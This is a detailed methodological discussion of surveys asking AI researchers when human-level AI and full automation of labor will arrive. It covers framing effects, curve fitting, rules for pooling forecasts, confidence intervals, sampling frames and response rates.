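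The size of the gap also depends on the probability at which it is measured. In 2023 it was ten years at the 10% point (2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL) but 69 years at the 50% point. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for years up to 2073, well short of the 50% FAOL date of 2116. Their median answer for 2073 was 10%, so their contribution to the 50% date comes from the shape of the curve that the analysts fitted to their answers.

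### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say the gap would seem to be a framing effect if HLMI and FAOL are the same event. They also acknowledge that respondents may see the events as less closely connected, or that other differences between the questions may have mattered. Several explanations can be roughly tested with the published data.

The instruction about undisrupted science is the easiest to check. Respondents with FAOL in front of them were free to allow for a world war or a collapse of research funding, and respondents with HLMI were not. Let q be the probability of a disruption serious enough to matter within some period. If the two groups otherwise held the same views, then

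P(FAOL) ≥ (1 − q) × P(HLMI, given no disruption)

In 2023 the average probability within ten years was 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI. If the instruction to assume no major disruption to science explained this gap by itself, respondents would have to think such a disruption at least 67% likely within ten years. The twenty-year averages, 12.3% and 34.7%, would require at least 65%. Some respondents may expect this, but it is hard to believe that the average AI researcher does. The instruction probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

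The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears whether respondents supplied years or probabilities, so that choice does not explain it either. Respondents who supplied years gave medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those who supplied probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50.

Another possibility is that "full automation of labor" sounds like a harder event than it is. The phrase suggests an economy without workers, and respondents who picture that may allow time for laws, unions and hospital boards, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues had time to study the definition and still misread the question that way, so respondents who spent a median of about 16 minutes on the entire questionnaire could too. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that individual respondents' curves gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found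 one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. He found no such split for HLMI. Two readings of the question could produce the two clusters, but so could a real disagreement about whether machines will still be unable to do some jobs a century from now.

The best-supported explanation is that respondents are prompted to think about the hardest case for FAOL but not for HLMI. All jobs are automatable only when the hardest one is, so the date for FAOL should be the date for that job. Just before the FAOL question, respondents are asked to identify the hardest job and date it. No similar exercise precedes the HLMI question, although the hardest task matters just as much there. A respondent who reads "every task" may think of typical tasks, such as writing a report or driving a van, and give a date for those.

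The 2023 dates for single milestones support this. The combined forecast put automating a surgeon's or an AI researcher's job later than HLMI, although HLMI includes everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. The 50% dates for surgeon, AI researcher and FAOL are in a logically possible order, with FAOL last, so only HLMI is out of place. The difference between jobs and tasks doesn't fully explain this, because solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which the questionnaire lists as a task, also came later than HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stressed how high a bar "every task" sets, and respondents seem not to have applied it in full.

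Respondents' written answers about the last jobs to be automated fit this pattern. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56, so AI researchers often thought that work like their own would be automated last. The pattern was already strong in 2016, when the median respondent educated in North America expected automation to take 41 years for surgeons, 124 for AI researchers and 169 for all jobs. The figures were 46, 80 and 131 for respondents educated in Europe, and 31, 109 and 104 for those educated in Asia. The Asian figures put the automation of all jobs five years before that of AI research, which is impossible, but only 97 people in the whole survey answered the FAOL question that year, so an inconsistency of this size is not surprising.

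The change in answers between 2022 and 2023 gives a further hint. Among respondents who supplied years, the trimmed average date came 38 years closer for FAOL, 32 for the last occupation, 12 for HLMI and six for surgeon. The FAOL answers thus moved about as far as those for the last occupation, the question just before it, though the margins of error are wide, at 13 to 62 years for FAOL and 5 to 59 for the last occupation.

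None of this shows which of the two dates is closer to researchers' considered views. Perhaps the FAOL series corrects a careless first answer, or perhaps dwelling on the hardest job makes people too pessimistic. Random assignment shows that the differences in wording and context together cause the gap, but not how much each contributes, because they always occur together. A survey could separate them by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the preceding series, and others the HLMI question after naming the hardest task they can think of. ESPAI has instead kept its questions almost identical from round to round, which makes its results comparable over time.

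Readers tend to see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He would merge the answers to both questions into a single headline forecast, partly to stop people from choosing the date that suits them. In the LessWrong version of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger thezvi writes of the two dates that "this contrast makes no sense". That is a fair criticism of the dates as forecasts, because machines will not outperform people at every task in 2047 and then take until 2116 to outperform them at every job. Both dates do accurately report what respondents wrote.

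### Other answers that shift with the wording

Wording also changes the answers to questions that don't ask for a date. In 2023 the ESPAI team wrote three versions of a question about extinction and gave each respondent one at random. In the broadest version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%. A narrower version covered only cases where the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because the broader one includes it, but the median answer was 10% and the average 19.4%. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

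The remaining version limited the broad question to the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the average was 14.4%, a little below the answer without a time limit, as it should be. One commenter on the LessWrong post named this limit as a source of differences between the answers, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

Wording had a far larger effect in an experiment on lay people. Karger and colleagues (2023), whose work Grace and colleagues describe, asked college graduates in different ways for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Because the prompt both added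 examples and changed the form of the answer, the result does not show which of them mattered.

Katja Grace, who has led all four ESPAI rounds, doubts that this carries over to her respondents. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she points out that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels bound to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt at a tiny number. If thinking about rare events reliably lowered estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about AI's social impact should have given lower figures than the rest, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. These are good reasons not to divide the ESPAI figures by a million, but they don't show that the figures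 are stable, and nobody has run the lightning version on AI researchers.

Some changes in wording make little difference. In 2023, half the respondents to a question on how much society should prioritize AI safety research saw an extra example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as the other half's (p = .564), so the team combined the two groups. The answers can also be hard to interpret. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* disagreed about what the panel's replies on slow and rapid progress mean.

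Adamczewski notes that a purist might describe expert opinion on these dates as "undefined or unstable", since some of the apparent disagreement between researchers comes from the wording of the question. A researcher who has never worked out a date for HLMI has to come up with one on the spot from whatever the question supplies.

### Why non-response cannot produce these gaps

Most of the people Grace and colleagues invited never replied, and those who did may hold unusual views. But non-response cannot explain why one framing gives 2040 and the other 2057, because the software assigned the framings only to people who had already opened the questionnaire. Whatever made them willing to take part affected both halves alike.

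Suppose person i would answer a(i) to one version of a question and b(i) to the other. Let R be the group of n people who take part, however unrepresentative. Because chance alone decides who in R gets which version, the difference between the average answers of the two halves is, apart from random error, an estimate of

(1/n) × Σ [a(i) − b(i)], summed over everyone in R

If the wording affected nobody, each term would be zero and so would the sum, whichever people R contained. A real difference between the halves therefore means that the wording changed the answers of at least some people in R. With 875 usable HLMI forecasts in one framing and 837 in the other, chance is not a plausible explanation for a twofold difference.

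People can still quit after seeing their version of the question, and if one version drove away more skeptics than the other, the two groups would no longer be comparable. In 2023, 492 people opened the questionnaire and answered nothing, but the two versions received similar numbers of usable forecasts, so there is no sign of this problem. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it. The most skipped question, on the years until machines could replace AI researchers, was answered by 90%. Even if everyone who skipped it would have given the latest dates, the median for everyone who saw it would be at about the 56th percentile of the answers received. Dropout could have had a larger effect in the 2022 round, since only 73% of its respondents finished.

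The argument applies only to the gap between the two versions, not to the dates. Suppose that, under either wording, the whole population of invited authors would have given dates five years later than the respondents did. The waits for HLMI would then be 22 and 39 years instead of 17 and 34, still 17 years apart. The wording might also have a larger or smaller effect on people who did not respond, which the experiment can't measure because they never saw a question. A higher response rate would help with both problems, but if the other authors reacted to the wording as the respondents did, a survey that all of them answered would still give two dates for HLMI.

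## How many answers become one date

The 2023 round of ESPAI put the 50% date for HLMI at 2047. Grace and colleagues calculated this date by fitting a curve to each of 1,714 people's answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average passed 50%. They used the same procedure for FAOL and for every narrower task, and it goes back to the 2016 round. Each step involves choices made by the researchers rather than the respondents.

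### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

The team first corrected obvious errors in the three points each person gave. For instance, when someone typed 2033 in a box meant for a number of years, the team changed it to 10.

Each person gives only three points of their forecast, and Adamczewski explains why analysts have to fill in the rest. They can't average one person's "20 years" with another's "30%", but they can average full curves, because each curve gives a probability for every year. Analysts also need curves to compare survey rounds, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one round and 2043 in the next.

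The curve that the ESPAI team chose is the gamma distribution, which describes a waiting time with no upper limit. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, measured in years. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, from u = 0 to u = t/θ

Here Γ(k) is the same integral taken from zero to infinity, so the curve approaches 100%. With k = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential distribution, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), where the event has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. With a larger k, this yearly chance starts near zero and rises.

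For each person, the team chose the k and θ that make the curve pass as close as possible to the three points. If the person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve minimizes

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

If someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits the answers closely. It gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

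Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which multiplies the odds several hundred times. The fitting criterion allows this because it measures errors in percentage points. Going from 90% to 99.98% counts about the same as going from 50% to 60%, although the first change removes almost all of the respondent's doubt.

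Adamczewski prefers a criterion known as log loss, which penalizes such misses heavily:

−Σ [p ln F(t) + (1 − p) ln(1 − F(t))], summed over the three points

He also tried other families of curve, including flexible ones he designed to pass through all three points. None of them changed the pooled forecast much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the worst ones missed the 10% or the 90% point but never the 50% point. He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

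### Averaging the curves

Write F(i, t) for the probability that person i's curve gives to HLMI within t years. The pooled curve for n people is

G(t) = (1/n) × Σ F(i, t), summed over all n people

The published date is the year in which G reaches 50%. Statisticians call the averaging that produces G a linear opinion pool, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces the method back at least to 1961. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters pools its probabilities for inflation and growth in the same way, with equal weights. Equal weights often beat more elaborate schemes, mainly because analysts estimate weights poorly from past performance, and for HLMI there is no past performance to use.

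A small example shows how the rule behaves. Suppose Ana gives HLMI an even chance within 10 years and Ben gives it an even chance within 100, and both have exponential curves. Ana's is 1 − 2^(−t/10) and Ben's is 1 − 2^(−t/100). Their average reaches 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1

which happens at t = 26.0 years. Ana's probability is then 83.5% and Ben's is 16.5%. The mean of their two 50% years would have been 55, and the geometric mean (the square root of 10 × 100) 31.6. The table adds the 10% and 90% points and two further ways of pooling, all in years from now.

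| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Ben alone | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Mean of the probabilities (ESPAI's rule) | 2.9 | 26.0 | 232 |
| Mean of the years | 8.4 | 55 | 183 |
| Geometric mean of the years | 4.8 | 31.6 | 105 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.6 | 26.0 | 70 |

Under ESPAI's rule, the early forecast affects the 50% date more than the late one does. If Ben said 1,000 years instead of 100, the pooled date would move from 26 to 49 years. If Ana said one year instead of ten, it would fall to 4.9. Ben's probability for the next few decades is already low and cannot go below zero, so extra skepticism hardly lowers the average. Ben has more influence at the far end of the curve. Ana is nearly certain of HLMI within a century, so the pooled 90% point, at 232 years, depends almost entirely on his forecast.

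The pooled date depends on how many people with very early forecasts take part, as well as on how early their forecasts are. If a third person joins and agrees with Ben, the pooled 50% date becomes 45.6 years, still less than half of what two of the three people said. The gap was smaller in the 2023 survey. Among respondents who gave years for HLMI, the median 50% answer was 20 years and the pooled date was 17. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answer reached 50% at 40 years and the pooled curve at 34.

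### Other ways of combining forecasts

Müller and Bostrom published median answers instead of fitting curves. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. If Ana, Ben and Ben's ally were the whole sample, the median time to a 50% chance would be 100 years whether Ana had said ten years or one.

With the median, analysts also get the same curve whether they take the median probability in each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski believed this but had no proof. For an odd number of people, it follows because the median probability at time t is at least p exactly when a majority of the curves have reached p by then, which is equivalent to the median year for reaching p being t or earlier. With an even number, the two curves can differ slightly because analysts average the middle pair.

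Means do not have this property, so it matters whether analysts average probabilities or years. In the example, both methods give an average wait of 79 years, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) shows that the two averages are always equal. But the 50% point is 26 years when averaging probabilities and 55 when averaging years. Averaging years produces a narrower forecast, which helps if the individual forecasts reflect uncertainty accurately but hurts if they are overconfident. Researchers have given conflicting advice on which method to use. The same paper treats the choice as an empirical question to settle case by case, and proposes a compromise between the two.

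The methods also treat disagreement differently. According to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021), averaging the probabilities of two well-separated bell curves can leave two humps, while averaging their values along the horizontal axis (here, years) always gives one. With two camps of researchers, that single hump would center on a date between their forecasts that neither camp thinks likely.

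The mean of the years is not a useful summary for ESPAI. Among respondents who gave years for FAOL, the median for a 50% chance was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. About three answers of "never", at 100,000,000 years each, would account for nearly all of that mean.

A stronger alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 90% is odds of 9. The rule multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the n-th root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives more weight to confident forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%. If the lower one falls to 0.1%, the average drops only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%.

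With two people, the two rules always give the same 50% point, because the odds multiply to 1 exactly when the probabilities add up to 100%. With Ben's ally in the group, the geometric mean of odds gives 36.8 years instead of 45.6. At 36.8 years, Ana is already so confident that her high odds offset the low odds of the other two.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that this rule typically does better than simple averaging on real data. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), it is exactly right when, for example, two forecasters are repeating the same evidence. AI researchers who read the same papers partly meet that condition. "Extremizing", which means multiplying the average logarithm of the odds by a number above 1, has also improved forecasts in tournaments, though *Forecast combinations* cites work showing that it does not always help. Extremizing would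 make the ESPAI curve steeper without changing its 50% date, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.

Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds directly to the ESPAI data. In nearly every year, some of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. He replaced extreme values with milder ones, but the answer then depended heavily on where he set the limits. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary average that ESPAI uses. ESPAI's method therefore works much as if the analysts distrusted any forecast below 10% or above 90%. He considers that degree of distrust extreme, since the questionnaire itself asks for 10% and 90% dates. Some distrust is still reasonable, because a respondent who enters 0% may mean only "very unlikely".

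### Forecasts beyond the years in the question

The published 50% date for FAOL was 93 years ahead, but half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead. For a person who gave that half's median answers, 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, several curves come within about half a percentage point of all three.

| Curve | 50% point | Probability at 93 years |
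|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 142 years | 28% |
| Gamma | 158 years | 26% |
| Lognormal | 229 years | 22% |

This person's 50% date depends mainly on the analyst's choice of curve, and could be 2165 or 2252. That choice affects the pooled date much less, because the pooled date depends only on what each curve gives at 93 years, where the three differ by six points. This may partly explain why Adamczewski saw so little change when he swapped one family of curves for another.

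The method has less information about people who answered 0% at every date. At least 15% of those who gave probabilities for FAOL answered 0% even at 50 years, and so must have answered 0% at the earlier dates too. Very different gamma curves fit three zeros almost equally well. One that rises steeply from year 60 is near 100% at 93 years, while one that stays flat for a thousand years is still near zero.

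Doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive cause a related problem. Every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the method can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives. Suppose a respondent gives five years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. The team enters "never" as 100,000,000 years. Any ordinary gamma curve has reached 100% by then, which is only ten percentage points above the respondent's 90%. A curve that had reached only 90% by then would miss the other two answers by more. The "never" therefore has no effect on the best fit, which reaches 99% within about a century.

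Grace and colleagues report that the number they substituted made little difference to their results, and this is one reason why. In 2022 they had used the largest year that any other respondent gave. The substitution distorts the HLMI date only slightly, because hardly anyone typed "never" in 2023. If a tenth of the sample were certain that the event would never happen, the other nine-tenths would have to average 56% before the pooled curve reached 50%. If Ben alone said "never", his and Ana's average would approach 50% without reaching it.

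### Combining two framings that disagree

The average also covers both framings of the question, so the 24-year wait for HLMI published in 2023 blends the 17 and 34 years that the framings produced separately. The published figure is a little below the midpoint of 25.5 because the analysts pooled all the curves instead of averaging the two dates.

Equal weights are a fair way to avoid favoring either framing when there is no evidence on which one produces better forecasts. They reduce the error only if the truth lies between the two answers, which isn't guaranteed. The combined figure is best read as a compromise between two ways of asking the question.

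Adamczewski uses this to argue for more pooling. Grace and colleagues kept HLMI and FAOL apart in their headline results but merged the two framings, and he points out that anyone who consistently opposes merging would have to report the framings separately too. However, the two framings concern the same event, defined the same way, whereas respondents may have understood HLMI and FAOL as different events.

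### What changes in Adamczewski's re-analysis

Adamczewski published his re-analysis of the 2023 data in December 2024. He used his flexible curves, took the median instead of the mean, and merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, giving each question equal weight.

| Pooled forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
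| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table puts the published 50% date for FAOL at 2110, where Grace and colleagues give 2116.)

The new 50% date, 2073, is 26 years later than the published one for HLMI. A LessWrong post announced the re-analysis under the title *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. Nearly all of the difference comes from including the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate and changed only the curves and the pooling rule, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. Readers who regard FAOL as a separate event, or who think respondents misread the question, have no reason to prefer 2073.

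The median curve starts rising later than the mean curve and reaches high probabilities sooner, because a minority who expect very early dates raise the mean at first and a minority of persistent doubters lower it later. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the published curves. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and calls the mean a reasonable option. He is much more confident that the spread of opinion should be shown next to the pooled curve. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended his work, and the group planned to use his public code for later rounds.

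### What the confidence interval covers

The published graphs show a 95% confidence band around the pooled curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* computed this band by bootstrapping. This meant drawing a new sample of the same size from the 2016 respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculating the pooled curve, 10,000 times. For each year, the band contains the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the average would vary if chance had produced a slightly different set of similar respondents.

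The interval around an average can be narrow even when respondents disagree widely, as a rough calculation shows. Among the 837 people who supplied probabilities in 2023, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. That spread implies a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 837 gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval extends only about 2.3 points either side of the average. Four times as many respondents would halve the interval without narrowing the spread of answers. The 2023 round had 1,714 forecasts for HLMI against 461 in 2022, which by itself would make the interval about half as wide as in 2022.

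Adamczewski replaced the band with one that covers the middle half of individual forecasts. For his merged milestone, those forecasts ranged from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A band covering 95% of individual forecasts would have filled almost the entire graph.

The shape of the pooled curve does reflect disagreement, though mixed with something else. *Forecast combinations* gives the formula for its variance:

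variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

For Ana and Ben, the second term makes up 29% of the total, and the rest is their own uncertainty. A pooled curve that rises slowly could therefore come from people who are all equally unsure, or from confident people who contradict each other.

The band also leaves out any error shared by all the bootstrap samples. All 10,000 recalculations use the same gamma curves, pooling rule and mix of framings, so the 17-year gap between the framings does not widen the band. They also draw only on people who replied. If researchers with late dates had mostly ignored the invitation, they would be missing from every sample, and the band would be narrow but centered on a date that was too early.

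## Who is invited and who replies

The pooled curves describe only the people who answered. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and received answers from 2,778 people, roughly one in eight. For some of the others, they could not find an address or the email bounced, but most never answered. Researchers not on the list could not take part.

### The list of names

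Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so surveyors have to sample from a substitute list. ESPAI uses the author lists of leading venues from the year before each round. In 2016 these were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at those conferences, because it split the addresses equally with another survey. In 2023 it tried to reach every author at the same two conferences and at four more venues: ICLR, another machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI; and JMLR, a journal. The 2024 round used the same six venues.

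This rule is transparent, and it stops the surveyors from picking experts whose views they like. It also has odd effects. A doctoral student with one co-authored paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Someone who published at these venues in 2021 and 2023 but not 2022 got no invitation in 2023, and a roboticist who publishes only at robotics conferences never gets one.

Other surveys have used different sampling frames. The Pew Research Center (2025) compiled a list of authors and presenters from 21 AI-related conferences and surveyed 1,013 of them, all living in the United States, between August and October 2024. According to Grace and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at computational linguistics conferences. Pew did not weight its experts' answers because no definitive benchmarks exist for this population. For the same reason, nobody can measure how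 much of the field any of these frames leaves out.

### Researchers at the frontier companies

Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team thinks its 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies building the most capable systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Industry researchers invited in 2023 also replied less often than academics.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some evidence on how their views differ. Its 25 interviewees disagreed about an intelligence explosion. Seven worked at frontier companies, which the study limits to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such a company, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted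 40 to 60 minutes each, covering whether AI would automate AI research.

The researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to that point through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and the people who had left frontier companies held mixed views.

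The interviewees gave several explanations for the difference. One researcher with frontier experience said that people inside the companies had watched systems improve quickly and had seen earlier objections fail. Company researchers also discussed the subject regularly at work, and their leaders encouraged it, whereas a PhD student said that academics who raised it risked looking like crackpots. Some company researchers said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. More skeptical participants pointed out that companies answerable to investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

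If experience accounts for the difference, ESPAI is missing some of the best-informed forecasters, but if selection or commercial pressure does, adding company staff would introduce another bias. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited for their range of views and involvement with the subject. They found some by searching papers for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", others at workshops on related topics, and ten through their own contacts and participants' recommendations. The seven company researchers recruited this way are too few to show how much earlier company researchers in general expect HLMI than academics do.

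The effect of leaving a group out depends on its size as well as its views. Write w for the share of the population that the frame misses. Let A(t) be the average probability of HLMI by year t among people in the frame, and B(t) the average among those it misses. If everyone in the frame replied, the coverage error in the pooled probability would be

w × [A(t) − B(t)]

Suppose frontier staff make up 5% of AI researchers and the sampling frame misses all of them. If they give HLMI a 70% chance by 2040 and everyone else gives it 40%, the survey's 40% is 1.5 percentage points too low (0.05 × 30). The 2023 curve rose by about two points a year between 2027 and 2047, so an error of this size would make the published date less than a year too late.

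ESPAI's list of authors may miss many of the people who build the most capable AI systems. This is a small error if the aim is to describe AI researchers in general, but a large one if the aim is to learn what those builders expect. Learning what they expect could become more important. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments increasingly to keep AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If that happens, most of the authors on ESPAI's list would be forecasting without having seen the best systems.

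Selection can also make the forecast dates too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### The invitation

For each name on the 2023 list, the ESPAI team looked for an email address in the person's papers, other AI publications and elsewhere. It found addresses for 20,066 people, or 92%. In early October it told all of them that a survey was coming, invited questions, and discussed concerns with the researchers who wrote back. Most people received the survey on October 15, got reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and had until the 24th to answer.

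In 2022 Katja Grace tried several versions of the invitation, and each drew replies from 8% to 9% of recipients. After several reminders the rate reached about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after a reminder. The versions carried different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about advanced AI. AI Impacts found no systematic difference between them, but Grace was also changing other parts of the email and does not regard this as a careful experiment.

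The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. This works only up to a point, because the emails named some of the organizers and linked to earlier rounds, which recipients could have looked up. Past rounds had also received a good deal of press attention.

The team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to one of two pilot groups, each containing 5% of the addresses. Response was substantially higher in the group offered payment, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the other pilot group. For a 16-minute questionnaire, the payment was equivalent to nearly $190 an hour. Depending on their country, people could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation, and in some countries only a donation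 was possible.

Paying respondents $100 instead of $50 did not seem to raise the response rate. Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in a forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and according to the discussion below it, the $100 payment had if anything lowered the rate. A critic doubted that a higher fee would put people off and asked whether the drop was statistically significant, but nobody replied with figures. AI Impacts has since suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

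### Response rates

The table gives the response rates for surveys of AI researchers. One of these, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), was about one and a half times the size of ESPAI's 2023 round. AI Impacts criticizes the survey's method for choosing whom to invite as opaque.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
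| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019, new sample | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019, ESPAI respondents from 2016 | 352 | 84 | 24% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI, 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | – | about 4,250 | 4% |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 (interviews) | 182 | 25 | 14% |

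ESPAI's response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% to 10%. The invitation lists grew about twelvefold between 2016 and 2023, which may explain the earlier falls, since larger lists tend to bring lower rates. It cannot explain the latest fall, because the 2023 and 2024 lists were almost the same length. The 2024 rate may have been lower because the survey ran in December, when NeurIPS meets and many people go on holiday, or because some researchers were tired of being asked, but these are guesses.

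Part of the fall in the response rate between 2023 and 2024 comes from a change in how it was calculated. In 2023, the team excluded 1,607 emails that bounced or failed, which gave 2,778 responses out of 18,459, or 15%. The rate would have been 13.8% of all 20,066 addresses, or 12.7% of all 21,800 names. The 10% for 2024 is a share of all 19,874 addresses, so the like-for-like comparison is 13.8% against 10.3%. If 8% of emails had bounced in 2024, as in 2023, the 2023 method would give a rate of 11.2% for 2024.

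Subtracting bounced emails from the number sent is reasonable, since people who never received an invitation cannot have declined it. But emails caught by spam filters do not bounce, so surveyors can't distinguish researchers who ignored the invitation from those who never saw it.

Exclusions further complicate the 2024 response rate. Removing the people invited by mistake cut the 2,052 replies to 1,580. Some of the people who did not reply were presumably also invited by mistake, but nobody knows how many. If the share was the same in both groups, 23%, the rate stays at 10.3% after removing them. If everyone invited by mistake replied, the rate among the people the team meant to invite would be 1,580 out of 19,402, or 8.1%. If they were less likely to reply than the others, which is plausible for people who receive a survey about someone else's field, the rate would be above 10.3%. The published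 counts are enough to conclude only that the rate was at least about 8%.

Whether such rates count as low depends on the comparison. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys. Rates tended to fall as lists grew, and Hamilton's analysis implied a rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000. ESPAI's response rate was above 10% in 2023 and close to it in 2024. Surveys of scientists and other specialists also commonly have lower response rates. However, Hamilton's figures are more than twenty years old, and a typical rate can still be too low for a reliable estimate.

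Some medical journals apply a much stricter standard. *JAMA* asks for a response rate above 60% and the *BMJ* for one above 65%. Every survey in the table would fail both tests, and neither test checks whether the right people were invited. Müller and Bostrom's overall 31% combines four very different rates: 65% for people who had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 49% for the philosophy and theory conference, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek AI association. Only the first group would pass *JAMA*'s test, and its members had the most obvious reason to expect human-level AI early. That group made up only a fifth of the people invited but supplied more than two-fifths of the answers.

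### Skipped questions and unfinished questionnaires

A response rate counts people who started the survey. For ESPAI, AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and counts respondents as having finished if they apparently saw the last question. People who start may still skip the question of interest, which is called item non-response.

Of the 524 respondents to the 2019 survey, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, and the team excluded another 14 for illogical or unreadable answers. The remaining 296 were 11% of those invited, compared with a headline response rate of 20%. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the sample's questionnaires, which may account for some of the missing answers, although the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020. If all 214 would have given later dates than everyone who answered, the median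 of the combined group would lie at about the 86th percentile of the answers received.

ESPAI lost far fewer answers in 2023. The software randomly gave each respondent either the HLMI or the FAOL question, and about 90% of respondents gave a usable forecast, or 13.5% of the people whose invitations arrived. On this measure, it did better than the 2019 survey, despite its lower response rate.

The survey showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which readers have sometimes mistaken for skipping. For example, a question with 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people was never shown to the other three-quarters. Because the selection was random, the smaller group still represents all the respondents, but with a wider margin of error.

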